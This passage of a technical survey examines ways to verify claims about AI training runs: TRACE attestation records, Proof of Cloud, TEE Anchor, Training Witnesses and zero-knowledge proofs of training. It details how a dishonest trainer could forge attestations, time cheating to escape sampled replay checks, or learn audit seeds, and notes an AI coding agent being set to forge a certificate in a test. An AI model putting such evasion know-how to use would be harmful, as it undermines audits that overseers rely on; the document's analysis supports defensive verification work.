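TrustMee's published components don't cover NVIDIA's GPUs or Azure's virtual TPMs, so it can't yet check a whole GPU training job or an AICert certificate. It should be possible to add both. One component can call another, and TrustMee used this to check a container's security policy on top of Intel or AMD evidence. A training component could similarly read the dataset and model hashes in a record and call the vendor's component to check the processor's signature. The hospital would then have one tool for records from different training systems, though somebody would have to write and vet the training component for each.

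### TRACE: one format for evidence about running systems

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, standardises the record rather than the checking code. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the Technology Innovation Institute and the confidential-computing software company OPAQUE developed it. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) dates its introduction to June 2026. That August, OPAQUE contributed it to the Linux Foundation, which now provides vendor-neutral governance.

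A TRACE record describes an AI agent or another program running in an enclave. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the project's page on the main index of Python packages, includes a sample for an agent that processes payments. It contains:

- the model's name, version and weights hash
- the type of processor and the measurement of the software
- the hash of the policy that the agent had to follow, and a label for how sensitive the data was
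- the number of times the agent used outside tools, and a hash of the log
- a reference to the software's build record, with its SLSA level
- a verifier's verdict on the evidence, and a link to an entry in a public log

The whole TRACE record is an Entity Attestation Token, an internet standard for signed claims about a device or program. Intel's and AMD's server processors don't produce such tokens, so other software has to create the record from the processors' reports. TRACE also reuses SLSA for the build record and the two main AIBOM formats for the model's components.

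This makes the record portable, so a hospital's software could find the weights hash or the policy in the same place whether the agent ran on Intel or AMD. Version 0.1 supports TDX, SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100, and the developers plan broader GPU support for version 0.2. They call the current version a developer preview and warn that format changes may still break existing software.

The underlying evidence is still specific to the vendor. The sample's measurement comes from an AMD processor, and the link beside it leads to AMD's key server. To check the measurement itself, the hospital would need AMD's certificates and the expected value for that software. If it accepted the verifier's verdict instead, it would have to trust the verifier as well as AMD. The Linux Foundation's neutrality doesn't remove the dependence on AMD, because the foundation governs the wording of the specification and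 not the chips.

TRACE does not currently cover training. Its sample record has no fields for a dataset, training settings or the resulting weights. The build record comes from a tool for compiling software, and it would show how a program was built, not how the model was trained. An AIBOM could list the training data, but the firm could write that list itself.

Developers could probably extend the format to training jobs, since these can also be confidential workloads. They would need to add fields for the hashes of the inputs and outputs, and run an approved program inside the enclave to calculate those hashes, as in Atlas and Laminator.

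TRACE could already be useful for catching swapped weights. If the firm keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to it, the hospital never receives a file to hash. A TRACE record could contain the hash of the running weights, provided the measured software calculates the hash rather than copying it from a settings file. The hospital could then compare that hash with the one in the auditor's report or the training record.

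## Proof of Cloud and TEE Anchor: adding a named host to the chip's signature

A hardware attestation identifies a chip and the program running on it, but not the building the chip is in or the people who can open the server. This matters because researchers with physical access to servers have obtained attestation keys and used them to produce attestations that pass verification.

Chip makers don't promise that their products will resist such attacks. Intel (2025) repeats its 2021 position that its memory encryption doesn't cover them, and it doesn't plan to issue a CVE number, the usual public label for a security flaw. AMD (2025) plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs have the same limit because they depend on a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney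 and Mandakolathur, 2025) includes "basic physical attacks" in what the GPUs should resist but excludes "sophisticated" ones.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the threat enclaves are supposed to stop. That objection is fair for a customer who distrusts the cloud company, but many customers want less protection than that. NIST's draft *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026) presents confidential computing as a way to address the security concerns of organisations that move sensitive work to the cloud. These organisations have usually chosen a cloud company that they don't expect to tamper with its own servers. The hospital, however, receives a record from a machine that the firm chose.

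A hardware fix is unlikely soon. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) says that a fix would require changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, and that waiting for one is "not realistic as of 2026". *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, agrees that software updates can't remove the weakness, so it will last as long as the chips do. Researchers are working on open, tamper-resistant chips, but the survey estimates that these are years away.

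Partial fixes exist. Intel says an optional mode on its newer server processors gives extra protection against some of the attacks. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates for a different problem that also requires physical access, as its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* explains, even though it had never promised to protect against that problem either.

### Rented machines and the trainer's own

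Suppose that a firm trains a model with an approved program, which runs in a TDX virtual machine and puts the hashes of the dataset and the finished model in an Intel quote. If the firm rents the machine, it controls the job but can reach the server only over a network, so it would need an accomplice to forge a quote from this server. Employees of the cloud company could open the server, but they gain nothing from a false record unless the firm pays them.

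Now suppose the firm buys the same kind of server and installs it in its own basement. The processor, the program and the form of the quote are the same. But an enclave is meant to protect a tenant from a cloud operator's software, and here the firm is both tenant and operator, with physical access to the machine. If it obtained the attestation key, it could forge a quote for any dataset, training stage or compute figure, and only swapped weights would be as hard to hide as before.

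The hospital can't tell from an ordinary quote which of these two machines produced it, so even a firm that pays for a cloud machine could present a quote forged in its basement. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that users can't properly judge the risk of physical attacks unless they know whether an enclave runs in a provider's infrastructure.

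The survey compares what the large clouds offer. At the time of writing, Google didn't sign any statement that a particular TDX or SEV-SNP machine was in its data centres. Someone could run Google's published firmware at home, and the attestation would look the same. Microsoft's certificate for the virtual TPM shows that a machine belongs to Azure, but the hospital then has to trust Microsoft's paravisor too. Amazon signs the attestations of its Nitro enclaves, but these have no memory encryption, so the hospital would have to trust Amazon for everything.

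### Proof of Cloud: a second signature from the data centre

*Proof of Cloud*, first published in October 2025, proposes that the cloud company vouch for the machine's location while Intel vouches for the chip. Its designers work at the Technical University of Munich, Imperial College London and Flashbots, a blockchain company that runs several of its own services in rented enclaves. The paper discusses banks, genomics firms and AI services rather than training, but their customers, like the hospital, have no contract with the cloud company and can't see where the machine is.

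The design involves four parties:

- The verifier, here the hospital, checks the evidence.
- The operator of the virtual machine, here the firm, runs the job.
- The host manager runs the software underneath the job, including the hypervisor, which creates and controls virtual machines.
- The hardware provider, here the cloud company, owns the server, guards the building and certifies the server's TPM.

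In an ordinary rental, the cloud company is also the host manager. In a bare-metal rental, the firm gets a whole server and installs the host software itself, so it could rig the software beneath its own job. The bare-metal version therefore has more steps:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the host software, including the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, and stores the results in the server's physical TPM.
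2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved software. The physical TPM signs a statement about this key.
3. The hospital sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with old evidence.
4. The protected virtual machine obtains an Intel quote and a quote from the virtual TPM, both containing the number. The Intel quote also contains a hash of the virtual TPM's public key.
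5. The hospital checks both quotes, the physical TPM's statement, and the certificates from Intel and the cloud company. It confirms that all the evidence refers to the same key and that the two quotes agree on how the virtual machine started.

In an ordinary rental, which the researchers call a weaker version, the hospital receives only the Intel quote, the virtual TPM's quote and their certificates. The cloud company controls the virtual TPM, so the link between the two quotes depends on the company's conduct.

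Proof of Cloud and TEE Anchor are mainly meant to stop a relay attack, in which the firm runs the job on its own premises and forwards the TPM requests to an honest machine in the cloud. Comparing measurements wouldn't expose the relay, because two machines with the same software produce the same values. The virtual TPM's key should expose it, because the key is bound to the cloud server's own host software and TPM.

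The security proof shows that the design resists an attacker who controls all the host software. However, it assumes that nobody can forge the chip's signature, and physical access has made such forgery possible. A firm with a stolen key might be able to combine a forged Intel quote with genuine TPM evidence from a server it rents. To rule this out, the hospital would need to know that the processor named in the quote is in the same server as the TPM. Intel quotes contain a unique processor identifier, so the cloud company could help by publishing its machines' identifiers.

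The researchers built their prototype on Google Cloud, the only one of five clouds they compared that fully supported both versions. They repeated each operation 500 times. A quote took about 0.55 seconds from a physical TPM and 0.3 seconds from a virtual one, and they put the whole procedure at roughly 0.6 seconds. On a bare-metal server outside Google Cloud, the Intel quote alone took about 1.1 seconds, but neither delay would matter for training records.

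Equipment is more of a constraint. The design needs a processor that keeps measuring software after the virtual machine has started, which Intel's TDX does but AMD's SEV-SNP currently doesn't. Arm's design would also work, but the researchers knew of no commercial hardware for it. The cloud company also has to issue suitable certificates for its TPMs.

The firm might object that these certificates often reveal the region and zone where it runs its jobs. The researchers suggest making the comparison inside the protected virtual machine and releasing only a yes-or-no result. The hospital would then rely on the comparison program, which it could identify from the measurements in the Intel quote.

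### TEE Anchor: certificates for an organisation's own chips

TEE Anchor, published in September 2026, does without the TPM. Sakurai, who works at the Japanese company Acompany, uses the identifier that is unique to each processor and that the chip maker's signature already covers. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for its identifier:

1. An administrator takes the chip maker's certificate, or an attestation from the machine, and checks the chip maker's signature.
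2. The administrator extracts the processor's identifier.
3. The organisation signs a certificate containing the identifier and the type of enclave, and publishes it.
4. When the hospital receives a training record, it first checks the attestation in the usual way.
5. It then checks the organisation's certificate and compares the identifier there with the one in the chip maker's evidence. It can also check a list of certificates that the organisation has withdrawn.

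If the firm forged a quote with a key from its basement server, the chip maker's certificate for that key would still contain the basement server's identifier. The cloud company never signed a certificate for that processor, so the hospital would reject the quote. TEE Anchor therefore covers the case that the proof for Proof of Cloud leaves out.

Sakurai certifies the identifier rather than the attestation key because the key changes with every security update to the platform. An organisation that certified keys would have to issue new certificates for all its machines after each update.

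In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took 5.2 milliseconds for a TDX machine and 5.5 for an SGX one, and issuing a certificate took at most 7.1 milliseconds. Sakurai counts this speed as an advantage over TPMs, but the wider choice of hardware matters more for training records. The prototype handles SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's enclaves, though the Arm test used an emulator. The timings don't include the work of keeping an accurate inventory of thousands of servers as staff install, move and retire them, which is probably the main expense.

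TEE Anchor doesn't examine the host software. *Proof of Cloud* criticizes a similar scheme from Intel for the same omission, because a dishonest insider could run an altered hypervisor on a properly certified machine and attack the job through software. The bare-metal version of Proof of Cloud would detect the alteration. A hospital worried about both kinds of attack could ask for both kinds of evidence, but few cloud companies could supply both today.

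Sakurai compares TEE Anchor with three other schemes that name a machine's host:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, which issues an attestation key tied to a cloud company | Covers only SEV-SNP, and AMD intends it for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner, or somebody acting for the owner | Covers only SGX and TDX |
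| Proof of Cloud Alliance, a shared registry of machines | Several organisations, by majority vote | Checking each machine is expensive |

Intel's scheme is the closest to TEE Anchor. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, and Intel has released open-source tools to create and check these statements. The signer and the owner can be different organisations, so the hospital should check both names. The scheme has no built-in way to withdraw a single statement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. TEE Anchor's withdrawal list is safer because the cloud company may sell the server long before the statement expires.

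### What the host still has to be trusted with

Both designs bring back the honest-platform assumption in a narrower form. The approved program inside the enclave writes the record, so the hospital no longer has to trust the cloud company to report the training truthfully. The company still has to protect the inside of its servers, including from its own staff. It also has to certify only machines it guards and keep its certification key safe.

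Proof of Cloud defends this assumption on economic grounds. It treats the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", because a cloud company caught attacking its own machines would lose far more than it could gain. The survey adds that tampering with a server in a large data centre would involve several people, who might leave traces or talk. It offers less assurance about governments, which can secretly compel a company to cooperate. That danger seems remote for a hospital's diagnostic model but might not be for a model that mattered to national security.

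The economic argument is weaker if the firm is one of the cloud company's largest customers. The cloud company could certify the server in the firm's basement as its own without opening any server. This would take a single signature, which is hardly more work than falsifying an AIBoMGen record. The firm would still have to obtain the chip's key. The lie would also be easier to investigate, because the certificate would identify a particular processor, which an inspector could ask the cloud company to produce.

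The hospital may also have to trust the cloud company's software. According to the survey, Google signs the firmware that starts a confidential virtual machine on its cloud, but outsiders can't see the source code or rebuild the firmware to check it. Proof of Cloud favors the bare-metal version partly because the host software can then be open to inspection.

If the hospital requires a certificate from the host, a thief can no longer use a stolen chip key alone to forge a record from just any server. The cloud company's certification key wouldn't be enough on its own either, though it would make the thief's own server look like part of the cloud. The thief would need both keys, or an approved chip key from a machine the company had already certified.

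Training records can also outlast the servers that produced them. Someone who bought a retired server could obtain its key and sign a record backdated to when the cloud company still vouched for the machine. Sakurai expects the organisation to withdraw the certificate when it sells a server, but the hospital would then have to decide what to do with honest records from the same machine. Entering each record in a transparency log when training ends would solve this by fixing its date. A factory reset before the sale would also help, and Bronk and colleagues recommend one whenever an Intel machine changes owner.

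The timing also differs, because Proof of Cloud requires a verifier to send its random number to a running machine, and the hospital may not hear about the model until months after the run. An auditor would have to request the evidence during training and store it with the record.

### When the trainer owns the data centre

TEE Anchor lets any organisation, including the suspect firm, certify its own machines. If the firm certified its basement server, the certificate would be accurate but would confirm only that the firm holds the machine. The same is true of a cloud company that trains its own models in its own data centres.

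The firm's simplest solution is to rent a machine for the run it wants to prove. This is easy enough for a fine-tuning job, but a company that has built data centres for its largest models is unlikely to train them elsewhere just to get a certificate.

Such a company would need an outsider to vouch for its hardware. Proof of Cloud suggests that a certifying authority could do this with tamper-evident enclosures and records of any intrusion. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, already uses human witnesses to confirm who controls a machine. It also plans to use TPM evidence and continuous monitoring, but the survey found that only the witnesses were in operation.

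A witness can confirm where a server is on the day of the visit, but the firm could open it the following week. The hospital would therefore need seals or monitoring for as long as the firm had the machine. According to the survey, visits to individual processors probably won't work on a large scale. They might be affordable for a firm with one or two servers, but a company with tens of thousands of processors would need inspectors on site almost permanently. The hospital would then be relying mainly on those inspectors to notice if somebody had opened a machine.

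## Training Witnesses: a certificate that does not rely on an honest trainer

A firm that trains on its own servers may have nobody independent to vouch for them. Training Witnesses, which Liu and Sharma released in September 2026, is designed to work without a special chip or a trusted host. A recording program runs beside the training code on the trainer's own machine and writes a certificate of the run, which others can check with little effort. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer wants to cheat and controls the training script, data, memory and storage.

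Training Witnesses is designed for machine-learning research, where conferences receive tens of thousands of papers and reviewers can't practically repeat the training behind them. The hospital has much the same problem with the firm's model. The firm would have to install a Python package and wrap a few lines of its training code, but it could keep its own script and use ordinary GPUs. This requires much less of the firm than AIBoMGen's fixed workflow or the enclaves that Atlas and Laminator need.

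### How a run becomes a certificate

Training consists of many updates. Each one takes the current weights, the state of the optimiser (the part of the code that decides how far to move each weight) and a batch of data, and calculates new weights and a new optimiser state. The certificate begins with a signed record of the starting state, the training function and a number that identifies the attempt. The recording program then does the following for every update:

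1. It records a sketch of the weights, which is a short summary, together with hashes of the optimiser state and the data batch.
2. The training code carries out the update, and the program records a new sketch and a new hash of the optimiser state.
3. The program uses these records and a secret value to decide at random whether to replay the update. In the tests it replayed 1% of them.
4. If it picks the update, it repeats the calculation with the declared data and compares the result with the record.
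5. It signs the record, which also contains a hash of the previous one, and replaces the signing key with a new one.

The program chooses which updates to replay only after they have been made, so the firm can't know in advance which ones are safe to falsify. The chain of hashes keeps the firm from deleting or reordering records later. The replays run on the firm's own GPUs during training, so no outsider has to repeat the work.

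A trainer could hide data inside the training function. The package therefore records the size and hash of the compiled training step, which works only on explicit inputs. A function containing a dataset would be suspiciously large.

To check the certificate, the hospital verifies the signatures, confirms that each update starts where the previous one ended, and looks at the replay results. In the tests, a single processor core was enough. The hospital also needs the starting weights, because the certificate doesn't cover how the firm obtained them. As with AIBoMGen, the firm could otherwise train on patient records first and begin the certified run from the result.

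### The sketch of the weights

The weights of a large model fill gigabytes, and hashing all of them after every update would be slow. Witnesses first shrinks them. Take a weight matrix θ in which each row contains *d* numbers. The program multiplies it by a fixed random matrix *Q* with *d* rows and only *l* columns:

*S*(θ) = θ*Q*

Each row of *d* weights becomes *l* weighted sums. The columns of *Q* are orthonormal, meaning they have length one and are at right angles to one another, so no sum repeats what another contains. The program does this for every weight matrix and combines the results into one hash.

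Suppose a row contains the weights 2, 4, 1 and 3, and *Q* has a single column of 0.5s. The sketch of the row is 0.5 × (2 + 4 + 1 + 3) = 5. If the firm raises the first weight from 2 to 3, the sketch becomes 5.5. To hide the change, the firm has to alter another weight, for example by lowering the 4 to 3.

A change δ to a row is invisible to the sketch only if δ*Q* = 0. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change must affect at least *l* + 1 weights in the row, so the firm can still hide changes, but it can't confine them to a few weights.

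When the firm delivers the model, the hospital can apply the same *Q* to its weights and look for the result in the certificate. The certificate also contains an ordinary hash of each released model and the values of some randomly chosen weights. The hospital would therefore know immediately if the firm had delivered a different model.

### Open training and open weights

What the hospital can find out about the data depends on what the firm discloses:

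- **Open training.** The firm discloses the model, the training data and the procedure. The hospital can confirm that the run used the declared data, and that a particular text, such as a question from its test, was not in it.
- **Open weights.** The firm discloses the model but not the training data. The hospital can still check that a particular text was absent, but it can't establish what the training data was.
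- **Access through an API only.** The hospital can check neither, because it has no weights to compare with the certificate.

To support the check for absent texts, the program records a second kind of hash, one for every run of a certain number of tokens in each batch. The hospital hashes its test questions in the same way and searches for matches. This would be very useful for detecting whether a firm copied the test into its training data. The search would not find reworded questions, since their hashes are different, and the hospital can't search for stolen patient records unless it has their text.

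These hashes may also reveal more than Liu and Sharma intend. In the paper's formula, the relation between two neighbouring hashes depends only on which token leaves the window and which enters it. Anyone with the certificate could try every possible pair, about ten billion for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and might recover the training text. A firm with licensed medical records would need a stronger hash before publishing such a certificate.

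### The chance of escaping replay

The firm could make an invalid update by declaring a licensed batch but training on patient records. The certificate would then list the licensed batch, and only a replay could expose the switch.

If the program replays each update with probability *p*, an invalid update escapes with probability 1 − *p*. The program makes each choice independently, so these probabilities multiply. The chance that *k* invalid updates all escape is

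(1 − *p*)^*k*

If a firm could repeat the whole run until its cheating escaped, it would need 1/(1 − *p*)^*k* attempts on average. For *p* = 0.01, the figures are:

| Invalid updates (*k*) | Chance that all escape | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 2.7 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 20 |

So a firm that falsifies hundreds of updates will probably be caught, but a firm that falsifies only one almost certainly won't be. One update can include hundreds of examples, so it might fit the hospital's whole test. The model might not remember much after seeing the questions once, but the firm could show them ten times and still have a 90% chance of escaping detection.

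The formula also doesn't limit how much one update can change the weights. The firm could train another model elsewhere and substitute its weights in a single invalid update. The hospital couldn't see that the weights had changed suddenly, because the certificate contains only a hash of each sketch. An optional feature stores the model's top predictions for each batch, and a sudden change in those might reveal the substitution. The chance of catching a single invalid update rises only in proportion to the share of updates replayed, so a 50% chance requires replaying half of the training.

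At a check rate of 1%, the average number of runs a firm needs to get one that passes is the figure in the table's last column, which doesn't reach 100 until the firm has falsified about 458 updates. In a remark, Liu and Sharma put the average at 1/0.01 = 100 full training runs, which they call impractical, but 1/0.01 is the average number of updates from one replay to the next. The attempts needn't be full runs either, because a firm that cheated in the first hour could stop as soon as a replay caught it and start again.

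A separate rule protects against repeated attempts by requiring the verifier to register every attempt and treat an abandoned run as a failure. The hospital would need to see that register and decide how to judge a firm whose earlier runs had all reportedly crashed.

The formula also slightly overstates the chance of detection, because it assumes that a replay always exposes an invalid update. The replay compares the sketch and the full optimiser state, but only one randomly chosen weight. If a firm found a change that the sketch misses and kept the optimiser state correct, the replay would probably miss it too, because the chosen weight would probably be unaffected. The bound that Liu and Sharma prove is therefore weaker than (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a small hidden change in a large model, it allows a chance of escape close to 100% even when *k* is large. The researchers rely on experiments to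 show that such changes don't achieve much.

### What the tests found

In the data tests, Liu and Sharma added, removed or replaced training sequences at various rates while the program replayed 1% of the updates. The detection rates matched the theory almost exactly and were close to 100% for every substitution rate that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

Training Witnesses compares its method with two others. The statistical test by Choi and colleagues couldn't reliably detect added data. A system that replays training from complete saved copies of the training state can detect it, but ran much more slowly than Witnesses.

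The altered sequences were spread evenly over the run, which favours the replay method because a modest amount of undeclared text then affects many updates, making *k* large. A firm that packed the same text into a few batches would be much less likely to be caught, and the paper doesn't report a test of that.

The system did well in adversarial tests. In the main one, the sketch detected every change the researchers show. In another, it missed some changes, but those barely affected the model's output. Kimi K3, an AI model used as a coding agent, failed to produce a convincing false certificate in eight hours. One agent's failure is weak evidence that nobody can do it, and Liu and Sharma say they didn't commission a full professional audit.

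The researchers measured the overhead on GPT-style language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, split across two NVIDIA H100 GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more GPU memory. Most of the extra time was spent copying the optimiser state off the GPU, in case a replay was needed, and writing the certificate.

That is about the same as the 11–24% slowdown on eight protected Blackwell GPUs, so Witnesses has no speed advantage over an enclave, but it is an option for firms whose GPUs lack one. The overhead tests covered only 100 million tokens of training on two GPUs, so they don't show how the system would behave on a cluster of thousands.

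### A secret on the suspect's computer

The recording program chooses the replays and signs the results. If the firm could make it sign false records, none of the other checks would help. The program runs on the firm's computer, so something has to stop the firm from interfering with it.

In the fast version, only software provides that protection. Liu and Sharma ship the critical part as an obfuscated virtual machine, a program rewritten so that people can run it but can't easily understand it. It uses white-box cryptography, which is designed to hide a key inside a program that an attacker can inspect. They assume that the trainer can't imitate this program, copy code out of it, or modify it without invalidating the certificate. They call this an engineering assumption, and it is the root of trust for every result in the previous section.

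The obfuscated program seems a weaker root of trust than a chip. Extracting an enclave's key requires getting past a physical barrier, whereas the firm can copy the program to another machine and study it for months. The paper also assumes the trainer has only "user-level" control, but a firm that owns the server can alter the operating system too. The program shares a Python interpreter with the firm's code. It repeatedly checks that nobody has changed its functions, but the researchers describe this protection as "best-effort".

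Anyone who stole the program's long-lived key could write a complete certificate for any model without training anything, because that key authenticates the first record of every run. The program also signs each record with a new key and discards the old one, so stealing one of these keys halfway through a run wouldn't let a thief rewrite the earlier records. AIBoMGen also depends on one key, but keeps it on the platform's machines. If the long-lived key is inside the obfuscated program, as the design suggests, every trainer receives a hidden copy, including those who want to cheat. After discovering a theft, the developers could release a new version and verifiers could reject the old one, but honest certificates from the old version would then be in doubt too.

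Most users would probably not check certificates themselves. The researchers run a public leaderboard, and trainers send their certificates to its website during training. The website checks each record as it arrives, signs the result and stores the data hashes in a compact index that anyone can search. The index can report a false match but never misses a hash that is in it. For a hospital that wants to rule out that its test questions were in the training data, a false match is safer than a missed one.

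A hospital that relies on the leaderboard trusts the website's operators as well as the obfuscated program. The operators or an intruder could approve a false certificate. The hospital could avoid this risk by checking the certificate itself, if somebody kept a copy. The leaderboard also lists unverified runs alongside verified ones, and its checks don't cover how trainers scored their evaluations.

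Liu and Sharma offer a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) as a stronger alternative to the obfuscated program. A zkVM runs an ordinary program and produces a mathematical proof that it ran correctly, so nobody has to hide a signing key in the program. The paper's formal guarantees assume a component this strong, but all the reported speeds come from the obfuscated version.

The zkVM would also leave a gap, because it hides values from whoever checks the proof but not from the firm, which runs it. The firm could calculate whether the program was about to pick an update and falsify only the updates it would not pick. The paper assumes that the choice remains unpredictable. The hospital could ensure this by sending a fresh random number after each record, but it would then have to stay connected for the whole run.

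### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A more ambitious approach is to prove the training itself. The firm would give a zero-knowledge proof that a specific training procedure, applied to a committed dataset and starting model, produced the weights with a given hash. It wouldn't have to show anyone the data.

Such a proof can be much quicker to check than the computation was to perform. Most of training consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose the firm claims that *AB* = *C*. Rather than multiply *A* by *B* again, the checker can choose a random vector *r* and test whether

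*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

For *n* × *n* matrices, the number of multiplications is then proportional to *n*² instead of *n*³, and a wrong *C* has only a tiny probability of passing. Zero-knowledge systems combine similar random tests with commitments that keep the matrices hidden.

Producing the proof takes the most computation, because the prover has to cover every calculation in every update. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Kaizen, a system that needs about 15 minutes per training iteration for VGG-11, an image model that is small by current standards. The paper calls proving every update of a large language model impractical with current techniques.

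Fine-tuning is easier to prove, especially with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single LoRA updates, each on one training example, for models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the slowest model, the proof took 249 seconds and the commitments another 554 on one A100 GPU. Checking took less than 4 seconds. At that proving speed, fine-tuning the model on 10,000 examples, one per update, would take about three months to prove. More GPUs could shorten the wait, but the proof would still take far more computation than the fine-tuning.

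Liang and colleagues avoid the problem with a protocol in which the trainer proves how well the finished model predicts texts that the auditor chooses. The trainer must commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts. They timed the main operations of a model rather than the complete protocol. Proving these operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The hospital could use this to test a secret model on questions that the firm hadn't seen, but it would learn nothing definite about the training data.

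A full proof of training would allow more than that. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to the dataset and the weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request any calculation on the hidden data and receive the result with a proof. The hospital could have the dataset searched for its test questions without seeing any of the records.

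### The problem of rounding

Besides requiring a lot of computation, these proofs are hard to apply to GPU arithmetic. They work in a finite field, a set of whole numbers that wrap around to zero at a large prime, where arithmetic is exact. GPUs round after almost every operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. For example, when rounding to three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each addition rounds down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

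This breaks the shortcut for checking matrix products. *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* add the same numbers in a different order, so an honestly computed GPU result can fail the test. Most earlier systems instead convert the model to whole numbers and prove that version of the computation, which differs slightly from the one the GPU performed. Small differences accumulate over thousands of updates, so the proven weights would not be the ones the firm sells unless it trained in whole numbers from the start.

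*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical solution for some computations. Its proof shows that a claimed result is close to the exact one, and both the prover and the checker may round. But the number of digits they need grows with the number of successive steps in the computation. Language models have many layers, and GPUs usually train them with 16-bit numbers, so the method probably doesn't apply to ordinary training runs yet. A guarantee that the result is close would also leave room for small deliberate changes.

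### A blueprint for the largest training runs

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes checking the GPU's actual arithmetic, with sampling to keep the overhead low. The aim is to let governments verify claims about the largest training runs, such as the total computing power used. One earlier estimate put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the computation needed for training, while this paper projects less than 10%.

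The scheme works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the training procedure, the starting weights and the dataset. All three can stay secret.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer of the model at every step. The developer publishes these hashes in a chain.
3. An independent device records hashes of the traffic between the machines.
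4. The auditor signs the end of the chain, which fixes it, and only then reveals a random seed that selects the steps to check. The auditor committed to this seed before training, so neither side can change the selection.
5. The developer reruns a selected step on ordinary GPUs and passes the intermediate values to a zkVM. The zkVM doesn't repeat the step. It checks that the values match the published hashes and recalculates a random sample of them, with the GPU's own rounding rules.

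With 4,605 samples from a set of values, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of them is (1 − 0.01)^4,605, or about 10⁻²⁰. The formula is the same as for Witnesses, and so is the weakness that an error in one value out of a million would usually go undetected.

Few of the figures behind this proposal come from measurements:

| Part of the scheme | Projected cost or time | Basis |
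|---|---|---|
| Making GPU results exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% of training cost | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100 GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for an improved program; an existing version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Proving the selected steps | About 0.33% | Calculated from assumed proving speeds |
| Deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Projection that depends on 13 open problems |

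The measurements show that developers can make training exactly repeatable with tolerable overhead, at least for a fairly small model on one machine. The overhead rose with the length of the training texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. Adding the existing hashing program would bring the total for the longest texts above 11%. The researchers apply these percentages to Llama 3.1 405B, a model almost 60 times as large, but they did not test a model of that size.

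The largest models also need tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several GPUs, but the estimate excludes it. In the researchers' tests, the settings that made traffic between those GPUs repeatable reduced its bandwidth by 64–89%. They expect that specially written software could avoid most of this loss, and that computation running during the transfers would partly hide it, but nobody has shown this for a complete training run.

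The protocol's central component is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change the model's weights. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has yet produced one for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. Their first target is a model with only a million parameters. They call this work the riskiest item on their list and say that a failure would force them to redesign the protocol. The paper works through an example with a two-layer network but doesn't test it experimentally. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a funding request for similar research, also describes experiments and prototypes as future work.

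The blueprint is valuable as a research plan, and the researchers are unusually candid about its open problems. But the word "possible" in the title overstates what the paper demonstrates. Thirty-six months from publication in June 2026 is mid-2029, and the researchers make that date conditional on coordinated progress across several fields. They expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years, so their approach might still be ready first even after a considerable delay.

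### Sampling and the need for a witness

Even with the projected speeds, a developer couldn't prove every step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full training step of Llama 3.1 405B would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. Proving all the steps in a run of 100,000 would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the assumed training budget. Their example therefore includes only ten proofs of full steps, plus more than 10,000 cheaper checks, nearly all of which cover single operations.

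This is enough for their main purpose. A developer who secretly trained on twice the declared amount of data would use undeclared data in half of the steps, and seven random checks of the inputs would have a 99% chance of exposing this. The auditor would have to check the inputs of about 1,530 steps to have the same chance of catching a developer who hid patient records in 300 of the 100,000 steps. The scheme is therefore much better suited to enforcing a limit on computing power than to finding a small amount of forbidden data.

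Sampling is also why the scheme can't rely on mathematics alone. The developer produces all the hashes and could fabricate a consistent set for a computation that never took place. The network device is there to prevent this. In the stronger version, the auditor owns the device and installs it on the cables between the machines. In the weaker version, the developer's own network cards do the recording, using software signed by their manufacturer, so the auditor must trust the manufacturer, much as it would with an enclave.

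The scheme also relies on secrecy. If the developer learned the auditor's random seed before the chain was fixed, it could falsify only the steps the auditor wasn't going to check, and every proof would still pass.

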